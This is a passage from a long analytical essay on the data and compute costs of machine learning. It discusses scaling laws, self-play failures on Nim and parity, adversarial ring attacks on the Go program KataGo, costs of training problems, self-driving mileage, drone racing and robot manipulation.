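Even plain fully connected networks improve with enough data. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), Gregor Bachmann, Sotiris Anagnostidis and Thomas Hofmann first trained such networks on the larger ImageNet collection of more than 10 million images. The networks then reached 95% on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories of tiny pictures. This was a strong result for a design that most researchers had abandoned for vision, but the same networks reached only 58% on ImageNet with improved labels, far below a convolutional network from 2015. The team also found that, as available computing power grows, these networks do best when most of the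 increase is used for training on more samples instead of enlarging the network, as one would expect from a design with so few built-in assumptions about images.

The choice between convolutional networks and transformers seems to matter little at the largest scales. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on a private collection of about 4 billion labelled images. Their best network scored 90.4% on ImageNet, similar to transformers trained with comparable amounts of computing. In earlier comparisons, the transformers had often used much more computing than the convolutional networks.

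*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* remarks that the scaling laws of the two designs have similar exponents. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) had reported the same pattern more widely, with better models lowering the whole error curve but not making it steeper. If a new design multiplies the data term B/D^b by a factor c and leaves b unchanged, it multiplies the samples needed by c^(1/b). With b at 0.366, a 30% reduction in the term would cut the samples needed by about 62%, whatever the starting number. A design that increased b would be much more valuable, because its advantage would grow with the amount of data. The difference that Li, Zhang and Arora proved is of another kind, because it grows with the size of the input.

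Patel argues indirectly that data matter more than design. Freely available models trail the best private ones by only about four months, which he attributes to data being easy to copy. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public service and train on them, but it can't see the architecture or the training tricks. This argument is suggestive at best, because designs also spread when engineers change companies or publish their methods, and rivals may find similar designs themselves.

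The image results show that cost and architecture are partly overlapping limits. A better architecture, such as KataGo's global pooling, mainly reduces the number of samples needed, though it may also change the computing spent on each. A developer can often do without such a design if samples are cheap, but not if each one costs $2. Someone who blames the architecture and someone who blames the cost may therefore be describing the same shortage of samples. They disagree only where no affordable number of samples would make up for the architecture's weakness, as seems to happen when transformers have to find routes through large graphs.

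### Larger game-playing networks

Network size affects self-play much as it affects language models. For *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros trained AlphaZero-type programs of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to make a row of pieces. They found that larger networks played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions. With enough training, a network ten times as large was rated about 350 points higher. When they chose the best network size for each computing budget, a tenfold increase in computing raised the rating by about 220 points.

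With ten times as much computing, the best network was about four times as large and trained on only about 2.4 times as many positions. By this rule, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much too small. Their developers had a practical reason to keep them small, because a larger network would have slowed the search. The small networks may be part of the reason these programs needed millions of games. But the rule comes from much simpler games, and nobody has tested how many games AlphaZero would need to learn Go with a network sized by this rule.

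Harder games take more computing to reach the same level of play. In Hex, Jones found that each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones tested boards only up to nine cells a side, so this factor may not hold for larger ones.

Enlarging the network doesn't always help. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* also covers checkers and Oware, an African game played with seeds. In both games, programs stopped improving as their networks grew, and those with the largest networks could become weaker. Self-play in these games produces the same few endgame positions over and over. The larger networks became better at judging those common positions but worse at judging opening positions, which matter more for winning.

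## Games that more training has not mastered

Nim is a much smaller game than checkers or Oware, and a child can learn its winning strategy in a few minutes, but programs trained by self-play have failed to learn it on a board with only seven heaps of matches. Go is far harder than Nim, and programs have learned it well enough to beat every professional, but they have a weakness that amateurs can see and that several rounds of extra training have not removed.

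### The winning rule of Nim

Two players take turns removing matches. On each turn, a player takes one or more matches from a single heap, and whoever takes the last match wins.

A player can find out who is winning by writing the size of each heap in binary and adding up each column without carrying. Each column gives 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If the result, called the nim-sum, is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win.

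With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sum looks like this:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 2, so the player to move can win by making the twos column even. Taking two matches from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which have a nim-sum of zero. This is the only winning move, because changing the twos digit of another heap would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, and players cannot add matches.

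The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap, and therefore at least one column. A player who faces a nim-sum of zero has to make it nonzero, and the opponent can always return it to zero. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps returning it to zero eventually takes the last match.

### Self-play with five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim in *Impartial Games* (2022), which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2026. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 matches, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13. The program played 100 games against itself in each round of training, so about 500 rounds make roughly 50,000 games.

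The team checked whether the network's value estimates correctly separated winning positions from losing ones:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Correct value estimates | Score for always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 94% |

The last column comes from counting positions with the winning rule, and assumes that the test positions for six and seven heaps were sampled uniformly. Few positions have a nim-sum of zero, so most are wins for the player to move, and always predicting a win would score well. The 90% for five heaps is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks. The network could not easily have learned this shortcut, because the winner and loser take turns in self-play, so about half of its training positions are labeled wins and half losses.

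The network's move suggestions are better evidence. With five heaps, the move it ranked highest was a winning one far more often than a random move would be, but with seven heaps it was hardly better than random.

More search did not help the seven-heap program. The opening position has three winning moves, but the network gave every legal move nearly the same probability and rated all the resulting positions as about even. After 4.2 million simulations, more than six times the number of positions in the game, the search still favoured none of the three. A conventional program could solve every position with less computation by working backwards from the empty board.

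Even the five-heap program could miss a winning move. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven matches from the heap of nine. The network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, and the search tried the right move only about nine times in 4.2 million simulations. In one six-heap position, by contrast, the search settled on the winning move despite the network's poor move probabilities.

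Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every position that could arise. A champion can steer the game towards positions it knows. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the heap of 2, and every later move removes a heap of 1. A champion needs to remember only that opening move. An expert has to know whether the number of other heaps is odd or even whenever the heap of 2 is still there.

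On the small boards, the programs were closer to champions than to experts. The five-heap program gave the correct opening move a probability of 97.9%. The seven-heap program was neither a champion nor an expert, and its rating against its own earlier versions rose but levelled off after about 420 rounds.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether the problem was self-play or the network. In the first, they replaced the network with a table with a separate entry for each five-heap position. The table chose winning moves about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. Self-play must therefore have produced usable training targets on this board, and the network failed to learn from them. But a table learns nothing about unvisited positions, so it would be useless on a large board.

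In the second, each player could take matches only from their own heaps, so the best strategy was to take one match at a time to avoid running out of moves. The network learned this within ten rounds. Zhou and Riis conclude that the network fails at ordinary Nim because of the arithmetic involved. The comparison gives this some support, but the network might have learned "always take one" faster just because the rule is so simple.

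### Why parity gives a learner so little to go on

Each digit of the nim-sum records the parity of its column, meaning whether the number of ones in it is odd or even. If a player can see six of a column's seven digits, and the hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then the column is equally likely to be odd or even, so the six visible digits don't help the player predict its parity.

Go is much easier to learn because most of the board still gives a fair idea of who is ahead when one corner is hidden. A network can start with rough patterns that are right slightly more often than chance and then refine them. Parity offers no such starting point, because no partial pattern is right more often than chance.

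The difficulty is not one of representation. A small network can compute the parity of n digits with n simple units:

parity = H(s − ½) − H(s − 1½) + H(s − 2½) − … ± H(s − n + ½)

Here s is the number of ones, and H is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. If there are three ones, the first three units switch on and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights come directly from the rule of Nim. The network plays perfectly with three heaps of up to seven matches, never losing from any of the 448 winning positions.

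Finding such weights by training is much harder. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah explained why. Suppose that the inputs are d random digits, and that the label h(x) is 1 or −1 depending on the parity of some unknown subset of them. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. For a network with output p(x) and a squared error, the gradient for one weight is

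2 × E[(p(x) − h(x)) × g(x)]

where E is the average over all inputs and g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. The only part that depends on the right answer is E[h(x)g(x)]. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the average of the square of this term over all of them is

E[g(x)²] / 2^d

So the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. The useful part is typically about a thousandth of the size of g with 20 digits, and about a trillionth with 80. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of examples, and the random error in an average of n examples shrinks only as 1/√n. Detecting the useful part therefore takes roughly 2^d examples, or about a million for 20 digits and 10²⁴ for 80.

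This calculation averages over every possible subset, but Nim always uses the same columns. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), Itamar Shoshani and Ohad Shamir proved that a network with one hidden layer fails to learn any single parity of enough digits when it is trained by a standard method with a little noise added to each update.

The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Each labelled example gives an equation about which digits count, and slightly more than d examples are usually enough to solve for the subset by elementary algebra, so 80 digits would take fewer than a hundred. The algebra works only because whoever runs it already knows that the answer is a parity, and because every label is correct. Still, this is one of the clearest cases in which a different learning algorithm can make an impossible amount of training trivial.

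Other results are more encouraging. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) that ordinary training can learn parities of a few digits when the inputs are suitably uneven instead of uniformly random. Starting with inputs that contain few ones can also help. Self-play might provide such easy cases, since the end of a Nim game has few matches left. But early in training its labels are often wrong, because the last mistake often decides who wins. Zhou and Riis found in earlier work that a modest share of wrong labels could reduce a network to guessing on moderately long strings of digits.

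### Showing the network the previous position

A network can avoid most of this arithmetic if it also sees the board as it was before the opponent's move. Suppose that the heaps were 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent took one match from the heap of 5. That move changed only the ones column. The network has to change it back, and it can do so by taking one match from the heap of 3, without adding up the whole board.

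In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 matches. Each of a million examples contained a board with a nim-sum of zero, the board after a random move, and every winning reply. Riis used 80% of the examples to train two small networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. One network took only the board after the move as input, and the other took both boards.

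The network with one board chose a winning reply about 8% of the time, however long it trained. Guessing among the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums would succeed nearly 7% of the time. The network with two boards reached 54% after 23 passes through the data, 99% after 67 and 99.998% after 178. At the 54% stage, all but two of its 46,206 errors on the test set were in the ones column alone. Riis does not know why that column took longest, and the experiment was run only once.

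The extra board is useful only because its nim-sum is known to be zero, which a perfect player ensured in these examples. A program learning by self-play would first have to discover how to reach such a position, and Riis leaves open whether it could.

Another approach uses computation during play. If both players always take one match, the winner depends only on whether the total number of matches is odd, which is the ones column of the nim-sum. Riis trained a network to imitate four simple strategies of this kind, then used them to play each test position to the end. Together, the results correctly separated all 2,000 test positions into wins and losses, while the first strategy alone was right 77% of the time. Two of the learned strategies gave the wrong result about a quarter of the time, so the network had not recovered every column of the nim-sum.

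### Cost, architecture or input

The failure on seven heaps may be due to too little computation. The programs used a small network and played about 50,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million for chess. With enough games and a large enough network, a program could probably memorise all 645,120 positions, though nobody has reported trying. Zhou and Riis say that adjusting the training settings made little difference, but they acknowledge that they did not search exhaustively and do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method cannot work.

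The board with 20 heaps has about 10²⁴ positions, too many for a program to memorise, so the program has to learn the rule. If the gradient carries almost no information about the rule, more of the same training will not help.

Architecture matters, but a suitable architecture does not guarantee that a network will learn Nim. Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, which reads its input piece by piece and keeps a memory, because it could update a running nim-sum as it read each heap. It still failed. Riis proved that a certain kind of shallow network cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size if the thresholds of its units stay fixed as the board grows. The parity formula above does not meet this condition, because its thresholds rise with n. The networks in his experiments do not meet it either, so the theorem does not explain why the single-board network failed.

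Changing the input made the largest difference in the experiments and required no extra examples. But whoever made the change already knew how Nim works and could have programmed the nim-sum in one line. A coding agent such as Codex, which wrote programs for simulated tasks, could presumably do so too. Zhou and Riis similarly propose giving a self-play program extra actions that are not moves in the game, such as calculating on scratch paper.

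Nim is therefore an exception to the strong form of the claim about training cost, at least for standard self-play on large boards. The problem probably extends to many other impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available, because every such game is equivalent to a Nim heap. Nim is still an unusual task, since the answer in most tasks outside mathematics does not reverse whenever one detail changes.

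In other games, search usually makes up for such gaps. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim. Its network ranked a losing pawn move above the winning one, but the search found the winning move almost at once. In another position, however, Leela searched more than a million positions without finding a forced checkmate in five moves.

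### Rings of stones in Go

Wang and colleagues found the failure in Go by training a program to look for it. Their attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of against itself. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. The attacker started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it improved.

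The first attacker took only about 20 GPU-days to train. It made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. This worked when KataGo did not search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. A second attacker, trained for 2,223 GPU-days, found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it does not detect the threat. It often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it loses the ring.

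The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. With that much search, KataGo is far stronger than any person in ordinary play. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, beat KataGo by two games to one in 2026 without using the trick, but he received a two-stone head start.

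Other Go programs share the weakness. The attacker won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1% against Leela Zero, though it had never trained against either. People have since beaten both with rings.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with rings. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that searched only 32 positions per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

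Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested KataGo's defence over a longer period and tried two more. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The table gives some of the results. Its compute column compares the attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, with that of the program it attacked.

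| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's compute | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same new attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| After nine rounds, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
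| Transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The attacker in the second row found a new trick, which is to get KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then rely on the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. All the other attackers used rings, with differences in shape that a person would hardly notice. KataGo had learned to defend against the rings in its training games, but it could not reliably defend against rings that looked slightly different.

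The nine rounds did make the program harder to beat. The new attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so more search would have largely protected the program from that attacker. The final-round attacker overcame this defence with more training.

The nine rounds also added about 6,600 GPU-days to the program's training, which is 13 times as much as KataGo's whole first run. Most of that went into finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Finding positions on which the program fails takes much more computing than generating ordinary positions through self-play. The defended program was also weaker in normal play, losing 66% of games to the version of KataGo it had started from.

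Tseng and colleagues nevertheless found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little training, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a program safe. Nobody knows how large the collection would have to be. If the number of attacks is manageable, more training could fix the weakness.

### What a second architecture can rule out

Wu, KataGo's developer, suspected that convolution was part of the cause. A convolutional network may work out whether a group is safe by passing counts of its adjacent empty points from stone to stone. If the group forms a ring, the counts can travel all the way around it, and the network may count the same points twice. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play provides little training toward a better method.

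Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in their transformer, even though a transformer can compare distant points directly. It lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer and plays too badly to win by ordinary means. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. The weakness can therefore appear without convolution.

Architecture may still matter, because a deeper or better-trained transformer might learn to judge rings correctly. This one had only 16 layers and was trained for 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 GPU-days for the KataGo networks. When it searched 32,768 positions per move, it won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at that setting. Another group's network, which mixed convolution and transformer layers, handled rings better than a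 convolutional network of similar size, though it still made mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never try a strategy that the copy would not use, so it may never learn that one of its own habits is dangerous. This is plausible, but the transformer result is not a direct test of it, because the transformer also shared KataGo's search and most of its training procedure. A proper test would keep the network the same and change the opponents, for instance by training in a league like AlphaStar's. The nine rounds were a partial test, because 18% of the program's games were against an attacker, but those games were not enough to remove the weakness.

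### Winning games and playing every position well

A rating based on normal games can miss a weakness like this entirely. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ring arises by chance in one game in 100,000. A program that lost every such game would lose only 0.001% of its games this way, too few to affect its rating. Fifty million self-play games would contain only about 500 examples. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can produce a ring in almost every game.

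In the terms that Zhou and Riis use for Nim, KataGo is close to a champion but not an expert, and it may not even be a champion against an opponent who can steer the game. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard between champion and expert, which a program meets if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and reliably get a much better result. KataGo fails this standard because an amateur who took over would capture the stones inside the ring.

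How much this matters depends on who chooses the positions. Someone who uses KataGo to study normal games will rarely meet a ring, but a company that let strangers bet against KataGo would lose money quickly because they could set up rings on purpose.

Measuring expert play in Go is difficult because nobody knows the best move in most positions. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, avoided this problem with endgame puzzles that split into separate regions, which an exact solver can combine to find the perfect move. The puzzles can test how different networks and amounts of search affect KataGo's ability to play perfectly, but they cover only the end of the game.

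In July 2026, after these attacks, KataGo's developers made their first official release with support for transformers. They described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks, and planned to use them for self-play as well. The new networks would provide a much better test of Wu's explanation than the small transformer did, but no attack on them appears to have been published.

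Developers can also repair known mistakes on a smaller board. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network trained for a few months on a couple of GPUs, only on 9 by 9 boards. Its training positions included many that the main networks had evaluated very inaccurately. In 2023 it was probably among the strongest KataGo networks at that size, but during the training it lost the ability to play on any other size.

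## Tasks where each training example is expensive

When someone finds a new way to beat the Go program KataGo, its developers can generate as many training positions of that kind as they like for almost nothing. But a company whose robot keeps dropping cups has to pay for a robot, a person to supervise it and replacement cups to collect more training examples.

### What a sample costs

Braun's chess run cost $43.20 and produced 3.25 million games. At about 100 positions a game, one cent paid for roughly 75,000 positions, including the computing used to train on them.

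Language models learn programming and much of their mathematics from problems with checkable answers. Each problem has an instruction and a grader, such as tests that the model's code must pass. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, and several agreed on a price of $200 to $2,000 per problem. A very complex software problem can cost $20,000, but this is rare. For some problems, the model also needs a copy of a website or app to practise in. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of the messaging service Slack costs about $300,000, but one copy can be used for hundreds of problems.

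Robot time has no standard price, but a rough estimate is $30 an hour, before repairs and rent. In 2023, researchers published a design for a pair of robot arms that a person can steer by hand, with parts costing about $20,000. Spread over 4,000 hours of use, the parts cost $5 an hour, and an operator might be paid $25 an hour.

Specialists cost more. Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers, said in 2025 that it paid an average of more than $85 an hour.

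| Sample | Approximate price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| One chess position from self-play | 0.00001 cents | generating it and learning from it |
| One checkable problem | $200–$2,000 | the instruction and grader, but no computing |
| One hour of robot operation | $30 | an assumed wage and a share of the robot |
| One hour of a specialist's work | over $85 | pay alone |

Expensive training examples differ in how many practice attempts they provide. A specialist can spend a whole day writing and checking a single problem. If that problem costs $1,000 and a model attempts it 300 times in training, each attempt costs about $3, plus computing. An hour with a robot might contain 60 attempts at a one-minute chore, at 50 cents each.

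### Long tasks and slow feedback

The computing for each attempt also costs money, and longer attempts cost more. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the example of an attempt that takes 500,000 tokens, which costs $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. If the model makes 64 attempts at each problem, a problem costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if it is used in five runs.

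The company behind this estimate sells carefully made problems, so it has an interest in persuading developers that cheap ones waste computing. The $15 is also the price customers paid to use the model Grok 4, which is probably higher than the computing cost. But at any token price, the cost of an attempt is about proportional to its length.

Models also succeed less often at long tasks. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a ten-step task in 2.8% of attempts and a twenty-step task in 0.08%. Each attempt at the longer task is twice as long and success is 35 times as rare, so one success costs about 70 times as much.

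In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and learns from the differences between their scores:

A_i = (r_i − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and A_i sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages that attempt. If two of 64 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, A_i is about 5.6 for each success and −0.18 for each failure. If all 64 fail, the model learns nothing because the scores are all the same, and the developer has wasted the computing. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted problems that a model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

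Slow feedback is a separate problem, because a developer can run thousands of attempts at once but can't learn from them until the results arrive. AlphaZero updated its chess network 700,000 times. If each update had to wait a day for results, training would have taken about 1,900 years, however many games ran in parallel. A developer could make fewer and larger updates, but if a business plan takes a year to succeed or fail, the developer can make only a handful of updates.

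### Learning to drive

In driving, samples are expensive and feedback is rare. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and Byrnes allows 30. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 30 hours is 750 miles.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said Waymo had driven over 300 million miles autonomously, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla's customers had covered over 18 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software by late November, including 7.17 billion in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. Tesla's software requires a person to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

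On these figures, Waymo has driven 400,000 times as far as the learner and Tesla 24 million times as far, but neither total measures how much driving a network needs. Most of Waymo's miles come from carrying passengers with a system that already worked. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, and it opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix later that year. Tesla's counter adds up the distances that cars report when they park, and doesn't show how much of that driving the company used for training.

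Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the gap in experience between self-driving systems and a teenage driver is at least a thousandfold, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. Those 16 years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 300 million miles would take 12 million hours, about 130 times as long, and Tesla's 18 billion miles would take about 7,700 times as long. Patel's figure therefore fits Tesla, but it fits Waymo only if simulated driving also counts.

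The human learner also ends up a worse driver. Newly qualified teenagers crash several times as often per mile as experienced adults. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it has to report its crashes to the US road-safety regulator, and outsiders can check the published data. The comparison is with average drivers, some of them drunk or tired, so it does not show that Waymo's system is safer than the best drivers.

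Serious crashes are so rare that checking a system takes a great deal of driving. In the areas where Waymo operates, the benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or one every 4.8 million. A system with a true rate of λ per mile has a probability e^(−λn) of driving n miles without such a crash, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/λ. A system would therefore have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or about a thousand years of driving for a typical American, before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was safer than average.

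Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also cited rare events as the reason for needing so much data. He estimated that safe driving without supervision might take about 10 billion miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). Electrek points out that his earlier figure was 6 billion. Tesla's customers have now driven far more than either figure, and their cars' software still requires supervision.

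Tesla says its robotaxis have driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes supervised driving. Electrek reports that the robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly their first 800,000 miles, about four times the human rate. That comparison is rough because operators of driverless cars must report even minor contact, while many human drivers don't report scrapes.

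Tesla has about 60 times as many driving miles as Waymo but a much smaller driverless service, so mileage doesn't explain Waymo's lead. Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and operate only in areas the company has mapped. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and lets its customers use the software almost anywhere. Waymo's choices made its task easier, which can save more data than improving the learning algorithm.

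Both companies also train in simulation. Waymo has trained its driving system on billions of simulated miles and has a world model that generates matching camera and laser-scanner data. Simulation lets a developer repeat a rare event thousands of times with small changes. The simulator must also predict how other drivers and pedestrians will react to the car, which is harder than predicting how the car itself will move.

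### Whether the car's computer is too small

The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering suggests that driving also takes so much data because the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion weights at 4 bits each if it stores nothing else. The human brain has nearly 5,000 times as many connections as that network would have weights. A leading language model typically runs on eight data-centre GPUs with a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory.

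The essay argues that if driving follows a scaling law like the one for language, a car's computer limits how well it can drive. Better simulators and more miles would only bring the car closer to that limit, and drivers may need new hardware before the software becomes good enough.

This is plausible for Tesla, but Waymo's results are evidence against a low ceiling in general. Waymo's cars also have to carry their computers, yet they already have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets they serve. Comparing weights with connections in the brain also exaggerates the car's disadvantage, because the brain also handles speech, cooking and everything else a person does.

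Byrnes thinks that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive from a human-like upbringing and 30 hours of practice. He anticipated and rejected the reply that such a system would simply be too big for a car. The essay's author still thinks size is a major factor, but says that world models also need new ideas before they can keep learning from new experience.

The size of the car's computer cannot explain why nobody has demonstrated such a learner, because researchers could run a network of any size in a data centre and test it in a driving simulator. Byrnes therefore seems right about existing systems. It is still unknown whether a much larger version of a known algorithm would succeed, because nobody appears to have paid for the experiment.

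### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing shows that a system can learn a physical skill with few resources when the simulator is good enough. Pilots steer small drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *MonoRace* (2026) recounts that in 2022 a drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, became the first to beat champions in head-to-head races. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023).

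Swift's network trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one computer with a gaming GPU. It then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. If Swift and the champions were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the wins alone are weak evidence that it is better. The times are better evidence, because Swift's fastest race was about half a second quicker than the fastest human one.

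The races took place on only one indoor track, which Swift had trained on in simulation and the pilots had practised on for a week. Swift had a motion sensor that gave it information the pilots lacked, and it reacted faster, but its camera had a lower frame rate than theirs. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash.

A network trained in simulation can fail on a real drone because the simulator gets details wrong, such as how air flows around the propellers. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected their simulator in four steps:

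1. Train the network in the simulator.
2. Fly the real drone a few times while cameras around the room record its exact position.
3. Measure how far the real motion, and the drone's own estimate of its position, differ from the simulator's predictions.
4. Add these differences to the simulator and train the network further.

The corrected simulator predicts

next state = f(s, a) + g(s, a)

where s is the drone's state, a is the action, f is the original simulator and g is the correction fitted to real flights. A few flights are enough because f is already nearly right. Another approach is to vary the drone's weight, motor strength and other properties at random during training, so that the network learns to cope with any drone in that range, including the real one.

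Few places have cameras that can record a drone's exact position. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that outperformed professional pilots in a room with such cameras and was competitive with a champion in a room without them.

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, with $1 million in prizes, provided a harder test. Human pilots raced at the same venue on the same dates. The winning AI team, from Delft University of Technology, then beat three champion pilots in a knockout contest. Its drone used a single camera and reached about 100 kilometres an hour. Other teams were far slower. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes an entrant that reached the podium in several categories with a top speed of 43.2 kilometres an hour in the main AI race. The knockout contest was short, so it is weak evidence of how the winner would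 do over a season or on an unfamiliar track.

### Why touch is harder to simulate

If a simulator gets a drone's drag slightly wrong, the drone flies slightly off course, and the network can correct for that. Small errors matter more when solid objects touch. If a robot's finger is a millimetre too high, or a cup is a little wetter than the simulator assumed, the cup slips. A correction fitted to a few successful grasps is of little use for predicting what happens just beyond the point where the grip fails.

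Clutter adds many possible contacts. Ten objects in a drawer form 45 pairs that might touch, and moving one can shift several others. Cloth and food also change shape. The simulator needs a model of every object and has to do more calculation at each step, so it becomes slower and less accurate.

Simulation can still teach some skills that involve touch. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in a randomly varied simulation. All of that practice went into handling one object, because a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The hand solved moderately scrambled cubes 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20% of the time.

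The alternative is to record people steering real robots. DROID, a public collection released in 2024, contains 350 hours of demonstrations that 50 people recorded over a year. Patel says companies have now collected millions of hours, but that this still isn't enough for complex, open-ended work.

At $30 an hour, ten million hours of recordings would cost $300 million, which the largest technology companies could easily afford. Price alone therefore does not explain the slow progress in robotics. The learning algorithm may be at fault, as Patel suggests. Or the recordings may lack variety, since a robot may learn less from a thousand hours in one kitchen than from an hour in each of a thousand kitchens.

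### Buying one skill at a time

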